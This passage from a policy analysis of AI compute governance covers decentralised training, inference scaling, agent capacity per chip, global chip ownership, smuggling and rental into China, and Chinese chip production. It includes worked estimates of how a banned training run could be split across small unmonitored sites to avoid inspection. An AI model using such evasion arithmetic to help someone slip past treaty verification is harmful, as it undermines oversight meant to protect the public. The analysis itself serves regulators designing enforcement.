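Scattered chips are less worrying than a single large cluster only as long as nobody can train one model on all of them. Such training is ordinarily difficult because the chips have to exchange results after every step, and an internet connection is far slower than the cables inside a data center. For a model with 70 billion weights stored at two bytes each, a full exchange is 140 gigabytes, which takes about 112 seconds at 10 gigabits a second. If each step needs ten seconds of computing, the chips will be idle more than 90 percent of the time.

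Newer methods, such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. With one exchange every 500 steps, the chips in this example would compute for 5,000 seconds and then wait for 112, losing about 2 percent of their time. Some of their work is also wasted because the copies drift apart between exchanges. In an early demonstration in late 2024, the company Prime Intellect used chips on three continents to train a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens. This took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is well below MIRI's limit but above the level at which its draft would require approval.

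Each site also needs enough memory for a whole copy of the model. Training takes roughly 16 bytes per weight, so a site with sixteen H100s, which have about 1.3 terabytes in total, could hold at most about 80 billion weights. Very small sites therefore can't train the largest models, at least with the simplest version of the method. The memory limit still allows a run of 10^24 FLOP, which is enough to train a model with 70 billion weights on about 2.4 trillion tokens.

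MIRI's draft would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100-equivalents unmonitored. One cluster of that size would need two years to perform 10^24 FLOP at full speed, or about five at 40 percent utilization. Twenty of them, linked over the internet, could do it in a little over three months, and at 2025 prices the chips would cost around $10 million. The draft would make the run illegal, but it would not require anyone to declare the twenty sites to an inspector. To prevent the run, members would need to know who had bought even small quantities of chips, or recognize the regular bursts of traffic between the sites.

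## Whether the regime must cover training, inference or both

An outsider that downloads or steals a finished model doesn't need to train one, but it still needs chips to run the model. A developer can also get better answers from an existing model by letting it run for longer. A limit on training covers neither case, so drafters have to decide whether to limit inference as well.

### Why the first proposals counted training

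Until about 2024, developers improved their models mainly by training larger ones on more data, so training compute was a good rough guide to what a model could do. Training compute was also practical to regulate, because only a few companies could afford a large run. Regulators who could stop anyone from training a dangerous model would not need to police how people ran one. Compute governance is still "a governance of training", according to *Beyond Training* (2026), which classifies ways to govern inference.

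In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI could raise o1's score on a difficult mathematics test either by training it longer with reinforcement learning or by using more computing power for each answer.

Much of the computing in reinforcement learning is inference, or running the model, because the model has to attempt a task before training can reward it. Producing a token takes two operations per weight, and learning from it takes six. If a developer generates ten attempts and trains only on the best, inference makes up 77 percent of the computing (20 of every 26 operations). If it trains on all ten, inference makes up a quarter. xAI reportedly used about as much computing for reinforcement learning on its Grok 4 model as for pretraining, the first stage of training.

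Companies also run models as agents, sometimes in large teams, to carry out long tasks. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. A cap on the size of training runs would not limit this work, even when the agents help design the next model.

### Ord's argument

The philosopher Toby Ord examined what inference scaling means for regulation in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) and revised the argument that October. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord 2025) cites an estimate that ten times more inference on a task can help as much as three to ten times more pretraining. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times more inference.

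A 10,000-fold increase in inference is four successive tenfold increases, so at the low end of the estimate the gain is 3^4, or 81-fold, and the model would match one trained with about 8 × 10^25 FLOP. At the high end, it would match one trained with 10^28 FLOP. Both figures assume that the trade-off holds that far, but the gains often level off after inference has grown a few hundredfold or a few thousandfold.

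Few people would pay for so much inference on every request. But someone who needs only a few answers, such as how to make a biological weapon, could afford to spend heavily on each. Extra inference helps most with tasks where the model can check its answer, such as mathematics and programming, and with tasks that take people a long time.

Ord expects heavy inference to weaken export controls, customer checks and the monitoring of data centers, because many more companies can supply inference than can supply a giant training cluster. But heavy inference also limits what an outsider can do with a model. If each task takes 100 times as much computing, the same chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks, and a thief who steals the weights still has to pay to run them. Denying chips to outsiders therefore does little to prevent a few dangerous tasks, but it is a much better defense against a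 rival that wants millions of AI workers.

Ord doesn't think regulators should abandon training thresholds. Large models benefit from extra inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still be those that took a lot of computing to train. *Beyond Training* describes a similar view emerging among researchers, who would keep the thresholds as a first filter but not rely on them alone.

Extra inference is of little use without a good model to run, so a cap on training still limits what inference can achieve, but the cap has to be lower. Suppose a treaty is meant to prevent anything as capable as a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. If users can get an 81-fold gain from inference, the treaty must cap training at about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. In the earlier example of a world with 20 million chips, that raises the coverage needed from 98.4 percent to more than 99.98 percent. If users can get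 Ord's thousandfold gain, the cap must be 10^24 FLOP.

Some outsiders already meet the precondition, because they can download a strong model. *The Epoch Brief* for June (Epoch AI, 2026) puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones in general capability. In October, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for cyber skills. In the November issue, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe an experiment with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model studied security fixes that hadn't yet reached users of the Firefox browser, and built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each. The researchers couldn't repeat this with Chrome.

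### Inference inside the training process

Ord treated inference before a model's release separately and was uncertain how much it could achieve. Grok 4 used about 10^26 FLOP after pretraining and didn't seem to improve much. But some Claude Sonnet models improved with almost no change in pretraining loss, which suggests that reinforcement learning can add a lot.

AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, shows how much the process can achieve. Two copies of its network played 25,000 games against each other, using extra computing to search through possible moves. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, and repeated the cycle. After 40 days the program was rated 5,185 with search, far above the best human players, and 3,055 without it, about the level of a professional. Ord thinks a similar cycle might work for language models but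 could also stall quickly.

This kind of inference is easier to regulate than inference by customers, because the developer runs it and it can count toward the training total. The European Union's AI Act counts it that way. But the act requires oversight only once a company puts the model on the EU market, so a company could greatly improve a model for internal use without European regulators finding out. A treaty would also have to count computing that one model uses to write training data for another. Otherwise, a developer could classify most of the work as inference and run it on chips scattered across many sites.

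### How many agents the chips can run

A limit on inference needs some idea of how much is dangerous. Here is an illustrative calculation for a model with 100 billion active weights, meaning the ones it uses for any given token:

operations per token = 2 × 10^11

tokens per second = 10^14 useful operations per second ÷ (2 × 10^11) = 500

agents per chip = 500 ÷ 50 tokens per second for each agent = 10

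So 10,000 chips could run about 100,000 agents. For an H100, this means 10 percent utilization. The number of agents rises with utilization and falls as the model gets larger:

| Active weights | 5% utilization | 10% utilization | 30% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 167,000 | 333,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 billion | 50,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 300 billion | 17,000 | 33,000 | 100,000 |

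By the same arithmetic, the 320 chips that could train a 10^24 FLOP model in 90 days would run 3,200 agents. The sixteen H100s that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored would run 160 agents, and their memory could hold a model with a trillion weights stored at half a byte each. Aguirre's ceiling of 10^20 operations a second, equal to 100,000 H100s, would let a single system run a million agents.

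The formula counts only the tokens an agent writes, and agents read far more than they write. To produce each token, a chip has to fetch from memory the model's weights and a record of everything the agent has read so far. The chip can fetch the weights once for many users, but it has to fetch each user's record separately. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how fast the 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, using calculations adjusted to fit 111 real test runs. Together, the chips could produce an estimated 20 billion tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if it had 128,000. At 50 tokens a second per agent, that is about 120 agents per chip for the short requests and three for the long ones.

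The type of chip matters about as much. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI systems, replays real coding-agent sessions to measure how many a system can handle at once at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives Nvidia's figures as 57.5 simultaneous agents for each GB300 and 1.4 for each of the older H200s. At those rates, ten thousand GB300s could run 575,000 agents, and ten thousand H200s could run 14,000. Nvidia sells these chips, so its figures may not be impartial, but the gap is large enough that a treaty would need to count chips by type.

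*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates the total number of agents by calculating how many chips can be made with the high-bandwidth memory that factories will ship from 2025 through 2027, then multiplying by the number of agents each chip can run. The result is tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's best models, or about 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is cheaper to run. Running around the clock, the agents using the best models would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. If 1 percent of those chips were outside a regime, the agents on them could do the work of 1.4 million to 7 million people, which is plenty for crime or military planning.

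### How fast capacity is growing and who uses it

In November 2026 Jason Li of Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity at 8-bit precision had grown 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Li combined chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs models. The index includes memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*).

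At these rates, each unit of computing supported nearly 1.8 times as many agents as a year before. A limit written in operations per second would have loosened by the same factor without anyone amending it. The rate may not last. Epoch AI estimated in May that capacity would grow 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and request length.

Developers devote a large part of their computing to inference. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between serving users and research and development in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), though research and development had a larger share the year before. Epoch AI found that final training runs took only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024. At Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese companies with far smaller budgets, the shares were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. Most of the rest went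 to experiments and other research. These are shares of spending, so the shares of computing operations could differ.

If OpenAI's proportions were similar in 2025, its final training runs used only about 5 percent of its computing power. A training cap would apply directly to that 5 percent. But OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and it could have trained a 10^26 FLOP model in 90 days by diverting 2 percent of them from serving users or running experiments. Inspectors therefore have to check that chips declared for inference aren't secretly training a model, even if the treaty places no limit on inference.

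### What inspectors would have to watch

Inspectors could recognize a large training run by the constant traffic between its chips, or prevent one by requiring slow connections between groups of chips. Methods like DiLoCo make both approaches less reliable because they train models with less communication between chips. Agents, however, can run with hardly any communication between data centers. A hundred sites with 100 chips each could run the same 100,000 agents as one site with 10,000 chips, so enforcing a limit on inference requires adding up each customer's use across all its suppliers.

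| Rule | What inspectors must watch | Who must take part |
|---|---|---|
| No training above 10^27 FLOP | Groups of about 320,000 H100-equivalents | The largest developers and cloud companies, and the few states that host or control them |
| No training above 10^24 FLOP | Groups of about 320 | Smaller developers and cloud companies, many universities, and most states with data centers |
| No customer may run more than 100,000 agents | Rented and owned chips, added up by customer | All large cloud companies and their host states, plus any smaller ones that could split up the work |
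| Nobody may run a particular open-weight model | Any server with enough memory | Nearly every state and owner of advanced chips |

Binding the leading developers would be a poor way to limit inference. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic also let Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to their models, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may not control the chips that serve those customers. A rule on inference would have to bind the cloud companies directly. That rule would still not cover a business that buys a few servers and runs a model from Moonshot or Z.ai.

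A rule that allows only tool AI would almost have to cover inference, because the same model can serve as a tool or an agent depending on the software around it. To tell which, an inspector would need to see what the model is doing, and that could expose customers' private work. *Beyond Training* distinguishes between monitoring what is running, verifying that an operator's account of it is true, and enforcing the limit. It criticizes engineers for developing tools for these tasks without a legal framework in mind, and lawyers for proposing duties without saying which tools would carry them out.

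Governments could instead judge a model before its release by what it can do with a large inference budget. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act already tells developers to take inference into account. Ord also considers a lower training threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to reason at length, but warns that this would complicate the rules. Either approach would keep most of the burden on developers, so it would require far fewer states and firms to take part than a limit on everyone's use would. But both depend on stopping a dangerous model before anyone publishes its weights.

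## Who holds the advanced chips already made

Limits on training and inference both depend on who controls the world's AI chips. At the end of 2025, those chips had about as much computing power as 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 percent of it and Chinese companies owned a little more than 5 percent. No public register of AI chips exists, so analysts must infer these numbers from indirect evidence.

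### How analysts count chips

Most estimates start from sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and combines their financial reports with analysts' estimates and press coverage. If a designer earned $25 billion from a chip that sells for $25,000, for instance, it sold about a million of them. Nvidia discloses the most, while the estimates for Amazon's chips are based on much less evidence. For most of the estimates, the top of the 90 percent range is about twice the bottom. Analysts then divide the chips among owners, using what suppliers say about their customers, what buyers spend on equipment, and reports of large purchases.

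Large data centers provide a partial check. Satellite images show the cooling equipment, and permits often state how much electricity a site may use. xAI's Colossus data center needed about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips in March 2025, so a site with similar equipment and half the power could power about 100,000. Epoch AI also started from power to estimate 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, which had disclosed the total capacity of its data centers. But the sites analysts have studied this way hold only a minority of the world's chips.

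The computing power of newly sold chips is growing about 2.5-fold a year, doubling about every nine months. Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, Epoch AI found in October 2026. There are signs that it has slowed further, but they aren't statistically significant, and some buyers may just be waiting for Nvidia's next generation. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is a tenth of the total stock at the start of the year. If the whole stock grew 2.5-fold in 2026, it will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of December.

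### Which countries and companies have them

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) give a widely used estimate by country in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They searched the web, company announcements, supercomputer rankings and records of AI models for large clusters of AI chips, and found about 500 from 2019 to early 2025. They counted a cluster only if it was on one campus and had at least 1 percent of the leading cluster's performance when it opened. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the performance in the sample, and China had 15 percent. Companies owned about 80 percent, up from less than 40 percent in 2019, which supports the view that a restriction should bind firms.

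The sample contained only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It included about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. China's share of the sample rose from 20 percent in 2019 to 40 percent in early 2022, then fell to 15 percent. Pilz and colleagues don't know whether the rise was real, but they think the country shares are reliable because they checked them against other data. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data for its own charts, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds.

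The size of the American lead also depends on the unit. American clusters in the sample had about five times the performance of Chinese ones at 16-bit precision, and nearly eight times when measured in H100-equivalents, which here take into account faster arithmetic at lower precision.

Customs records now allow a more complete estimate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself. The US share is consistent with the estimate by Pilz and colleagues, but China's share is smaller than they found.

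Ownership of these chips is more concentrated than their location. The table combines several of Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, and the last row is the remainder.

| Owner | Share of the world's AI computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 25% | 5 million |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together | About 46% | 9 million |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | Just over 5% | 1 million |
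| xAI | About 3% | 0.7 million |
| Everyone else | About 20% | 4 million |

Google and the other four companies in the top two rows held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, up from 63 percent in early 2024. All five are American, so a US law on these companies could cover most of this computing power. But the remaining 29 percent is almost 6 million H100-equivalents, which by the earlier arithmetic is enough for 18 simultaneous training runs of 10^27 FLOP.

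China's share looks much smaller by ownership than by location, largely because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) leaves out smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips brings China to almost 2 million H100-equivalents, about 9 percent of the world total, which is close to the customs figure. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

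### Owners, renters and the law

The companies that train frontier models mostly don't own the chips they use. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI also lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to its competitor SpaceXAI. Google owns chips, but much of its computing power is unavailable to Google DeepMind because Google rents it to other firms or needs it for other products.

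Megaspeed, a Singapore company, owns Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers, including some in Malaysia. It rents computing power to Chinese companies, as Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. American export law still applies to these chips abroad. Megaspeed's ownership is also unclear. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

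A restriction based on territory would cover the chips in Malaysia only if Malaysia joined. One that applied to owners would need Singapore to join, and one that applied to developers would need China to join. The United States can refuse to license more chips for Megaspeed without the help of any of these countries, but that wouldn't recover the chips the company already has.

### Smuggling into China

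In October 2023, the think tank CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring only hundreds of restricted AI chips into China that year, or perhaps a few thousand. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) argued that smuggling had probably become large enough to significantly undermine American controls. Its median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a 90 percent range of 20,000 to 800,000.

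Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extended the estimate through 2025 and approached it from two directions. Indictments and press investigations describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that suppliers diverted or that went missing. Epoch AI adjusted this number for allegations that may be false and for smuggling that nobody noticed, assuming that investigators had found anywhere from 10 to 80 percent of it. That gave a median of about 530,000. Multiplying the number of sellers inside China by the amount each seems to sell gave about 700,000. The combined estimate is close to the upper figure because of how Epoch AI averaged the two:

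| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates aren't independent, since ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. They also rely on a few large cases. Two cases account for almost 90 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company, though they explicitly say only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. In the other, Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed imported about 50,000 more chips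 than Nvidia could find in the company's data centers. When Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026, prosecutors had not yet proved most of the allegations in court. One case that ended in a plea deal involved fewer than 2,000 H100s.

Trade records offer some independent evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though customs data can disagree for other reasons. C4ADS could document only 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought over about six months, and 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million in total. It says its numbers almost certainly understate the problem. Large-scale smuggling seems very likely, but nobody can say with much confidence whether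 it supplied a fifth of China's AI computing power or more than half.

If one developer could use all 660,000 H100-equivalents together, it could train two models of 10^27 FLOP each in 90 days. Most of the chips are probably too scattered for that. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. That many chips could do nearly enough computation in 90 days to exceed MIRI's limit, but far too little to exceed a limit of 10^27 FLOP.

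### Rental abroad

Until November 2026, American rules generally let Chinese customers rent restricted chips in other countries, with some limits on who could rent them and for what. There is no reliable total of the chips they rented. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department gave none even when it announced a rule against the practice. Megaspeed gives some sense of the scale, because Nvidia found about 86,000 of the company's chips, though some may have served customers from outside China. If a few other companies did similar business, Chinese developers could have had access to hundreds of thousands of chips.

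The new rule requires overseas data centers that serve companies from China, Russia and several other countries to identify their users. It also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion. Tang reports that the rule took effect at once, but according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), companies have 90 days to comply. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* had argued that without such customer checks, the American government couldn't know how China uses the computing power it rents. If data centers comply, the government may soon have a much better count of that computing power.

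Access to rented chips is easier to stop than access to smuggled ones, because a data center can cut off a customer in minutes. No provider can cut off the owner of a smuggled chip, who can also sell it openly and legally inside China.

### Licensed sales

The United States has also let Nvidia sell some chips to China. China imported almost $18 billion worth of the H20 between its launch in 2024 and the American block in April 2025. Epoch AI counts these chips as only about 220,000 H100-equivalents. At roughly $25,000 per H100, the price implied by Epoch AI's smuggling figures, the same computing power would have cost about $5.5 billion. Chinese buyers therefore paid more than three times as much per operation, although the H20's fast memory makes it better at inference than this comparison suggests.

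After Washington lifted its block on the H20 in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports of the chip. In December President Trump said the United States would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which does about as many operations a second as an H100 but has more memory. Under the case-by-case licensing that began in January 2026, the US government collects a 25 percent tariff, which it can do because the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. Sellers have to show that the exports won't reduce supply for American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

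Washington then approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The head of the agency that grants the licenses pressed staff to work faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But deliveries were still negligible in July, according to Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August. Each buyer was apparently allowed up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Hong Kong, where those chips were supposed to stay, didn't have enough electricity to run them.

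By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing wouldn't approve large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the previous quarter but was no longer shipping any. Kress gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. At $25,000 each, that quarter's sales would come to fewer than 100,000 chips, so they can't account for all 600,000 in Hong Kong. The public reports don't explain the difference.

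The chips in Hong Kong have about as much computing power as all the chips Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Beijing kept the Hong Kong chips out of the mainland, even though Chinese developers were short of chips, because it wants China to depend less on American technology. This weakens the argument that China would accept limits on AI in exchange for chips. A better offer might still interest Beijing, since the H200 belongs to an older generation than Nvidia's best chips, but the United States hasn't made one.

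### What happens to chips after a cutoff

A coalition that controls chip production can control who gets new chips, but chips already in a data center can keep running without ASML or TSMC as long as they have electricity, cooling and occasional spare parts. If every foreign supplier had stopped selling to China at the end of 2025, China would still have had almost 2 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips, which is more than enough to exceed a cap as high as 10^27 FLOP. Without China's consent, coalition members would have to wait many years for those chips to wear out.

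AI chips generally work for several years, though exactly how long is disputed. They lose their competitive value sooner. Epoch AI found that about four years after a generation of Nvidia chips appears, that generation and its predecessors tend to provide less than half of the total computing power from Nvidia chips. Performance per dollar also rises each year. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's GB300 offered about 2.3 times as much per dollar as the H100, by Epoch AI's figures. An owner short of electricity or space may scrap a working chip to make room for a better one.

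If the world's stock of computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, today's chips will provide 40 percent of it in one year, 16 percent in two and 6 percent in three. A regime that registered every new chip would soon cover most of the world's computing power, even if it never found any of the old ones. But the old chips could still train anything they can train now, and if a treaty stopped chip production, their share of the total wouldn't shrink.

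Better methods can also make an aging chip more dangerous. Suppose a tenth of an outsider's chips fail each year while training efficiency doubles. The outsider's effective computing power would grow 1.8-fold a year (0.9 × 2). After three years, it could train a model that would have taken nearly six times as many chips at the start, without buying any new ones. Members would have to find the old chips and then monitor, buy or disable them. Smuggled chips will be the hardest to find. Epoch AI estimates that nearly three quarters of their computing power arrived in 2025, so most of them probably have years of use left.

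## Whether China can make its own advanced chips

If foreign suppliers cut China off, its future computing power would depend on its own factories, which already make AI chips in large numbers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of about 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4 percent of what Nvidia will ship, but by the earlier arithmetic it would be enough for two simultaneous training runs of 10^27 FLOP.

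Much of this output relies on foreign parts that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. How long a coalition could hold China back therefore depends on how soon China can do without those parts.

### The stages of production

The dates in this table are rough judgments, and they assume that the present export controls continue.

| Stage | Leading suppliers | What China can do now | When China might have a competitive substitute |
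|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell most of it | Make tools for some steps | Around 2030 |
| Lithography | ASML makes all EUV machines and most advanced DUV machines | Build its first advanced DUV machines and an EUV prototype | Late 2020s for DUV, after 2030 for EUV |
| Other equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA sell most of it | Make many of the machines, but few of the best inspection tools | Late 2020s for many machines |
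| Fabrication | TSMC makes most leading-edge processors | Make processors about half as dense as TSMC's | After 2030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it | Make small amounts, most of which don't work | 2028 or later |
| Packaging | TSMC does most of it for AI chips | Package chips in large numbers, with less advanced methods | Before 2030 |

Engineers use design software to lay out the billions of transistors on a chip. The United States stopped the leading suppliers from selling it to China for several weeks in mid-2025, then lifted the restriction during trade talks. Software is a weaker chokepoint than machinery because a chip design firm can keep using copies it already has, losing only updates and support.

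Besides lithography machines, a chip factory needs equipment that lays down thin films, etches patterns into them, polishes the wafer and inspects it for defects. Chinese suppliers such as Naura make many of these machines. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has also stockpiled foreign ones, partly because allied governments often copied American restrictions only months later. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates that Huawei's own network of chip factories spent $7.3 billion on equipment in 2024. That made Huawei the world's fourth-largest buyer, two years after it had bought almost none. Huawei has also created a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines.

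China is closest to self-sufficiency in packaging. Companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and they can still import most of the machines for the newest methods. But AI chips need an especially precise kind of packaging, which TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* still lists with advanced processors and HBM as technologies that China has great difficulty getting.

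### Printing small features with older machines

SMIC makes advanced processors with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, because ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China. The finest pattern a lithography machine can print in one exposure follows from a formula:

smallest half-pitch = *k* × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture describes how wide an angle of light the lens can collect, and *k* depends on the factory's methods but can't fall much below 0.28. The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers (nm) and have an aperture of 1.35, so the smallest half-pitch is about 40 nm, which puts the lines at least 80 nm apart. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so even with a smaller aperture of 0.33, the formula gives a minimum spacing of about 23 nm, though real machines do somewhat worse.

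The densest wiring in a "7 nm" chip has lines roughly 40 nm apart. (The name refers to a generation of technology and no longer matches the size of anything on the chip.) A DUV machine can print this wiring in two passes, with the second set of lines in the gaps left by the first. Four passes would allow lines 20 nm apart.

Each pass requires more coating, exposing, etching and cleaning. A layer that takes four exposures occupies a lithography machine four times as long, so the factory needs more machines to make the same number of wafers. The patterns have to line up to within a few nanometers, or neighboring wires will touch. Small losses also add up. If a process needed 30 extra passes and each one ruined 1 percent of the chips, only 74 percent would survive.

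Yield, the share of chips that work, also depends on their size, because a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, then

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

In an example from Epoch AI, if 70 percent of the copies of a 137 mm² Huawei phone processor work, the same density of defects would leave only 12 percent of 800 mm² processors working. By the same formula, about 35 percent of 400 mm² processors and 18 percent of 665 mm² processors would work.

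Those two sizes matter because Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two pieces of silicon (dies) of about 665 mm² each, while its successor, the Ascend 950, contains two of about 400 mm². A 300 mm wafer fits about 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones. At these yields, it would produce 14 usable large dies or 50 small ones, so the switch would double the amount of usable silicon. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably switched for this reason, even though the 950 performs fewer operations per second than the 910C.

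Here is an illustrative comparison for the smaller dies at two yields, with an invented price of $10,000 per wafer:

| | 35% yield | 70% yield |
|---|---|---|
| Usable dies per wafer | 50 | 100 |
| Two-die chips per wafer | 25 | 50 |
| Silicon cost per chip | $400 | $200 |
| Wafers per month for 1.5 million chips a year | 5,000 | 2,500 |

Low yield doubles the cost of the silicon, but $400 is little compared with the many thousands of dollars an AI chip sells for. SMIC also has enough wafers. Patel and colleagues put its capacity for 7 nm and better processes at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, which they consider conservative. Even at 35 percent yield, 1.5 million chips a year would take about a ninth of that capacity, though phone processors compete for it too.

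Multiple exposures therefore let China make plenty of processors, but not the best ones. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's leading process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. SMIC could increase its density by adding exposures, but that would lower yields and slow production. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at roughly the 5 nm level until at least the end of the decade.

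Huawei hopes to get around this limit by stacking one layer of processor circuits on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031, but the first Ascend chip with stacked circuits isn't due until 2030. Stacking also lowers yield, because both layers must work. If 70 percent of small phone dies work and the factory bonds them without sorting out the bad ones, about half of the two-layer stacks will work. If the factory does the same with 800 mm² dies at 12 percent yield, just over 1 percent of the stacks will work.

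### China's own lithography machines

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. The government aims to produce working chips with it by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. The machine is still crude. TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* says the team salvaged some parts from older machines, bought others through middlemen, and has had great trouble copying the mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

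Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* notes that ASML's chief executive said that April China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV. The prototype suggests that China is further along than he thought, but mass production can still come long after the first working chips. ASML shipped its first demonstration machines in 2006, and chipmakers didn't use EUV in volume until about 2019. China may go faster because it knows that the method works and can study ASML's parts. To reach mass production by 2030, it would have to complete in about five years a process that took ASML about thirteen.

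China has since become more open about its efforts. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed in October 2026 that the country was developing its own EUV lithography. Around the same time, the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt prototype of an EUV light source, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML needed about 250 watts before EUV was fast enough for mass production. A machine with a 15-watt source would expose wafers at roughly 6 percent of that speed.

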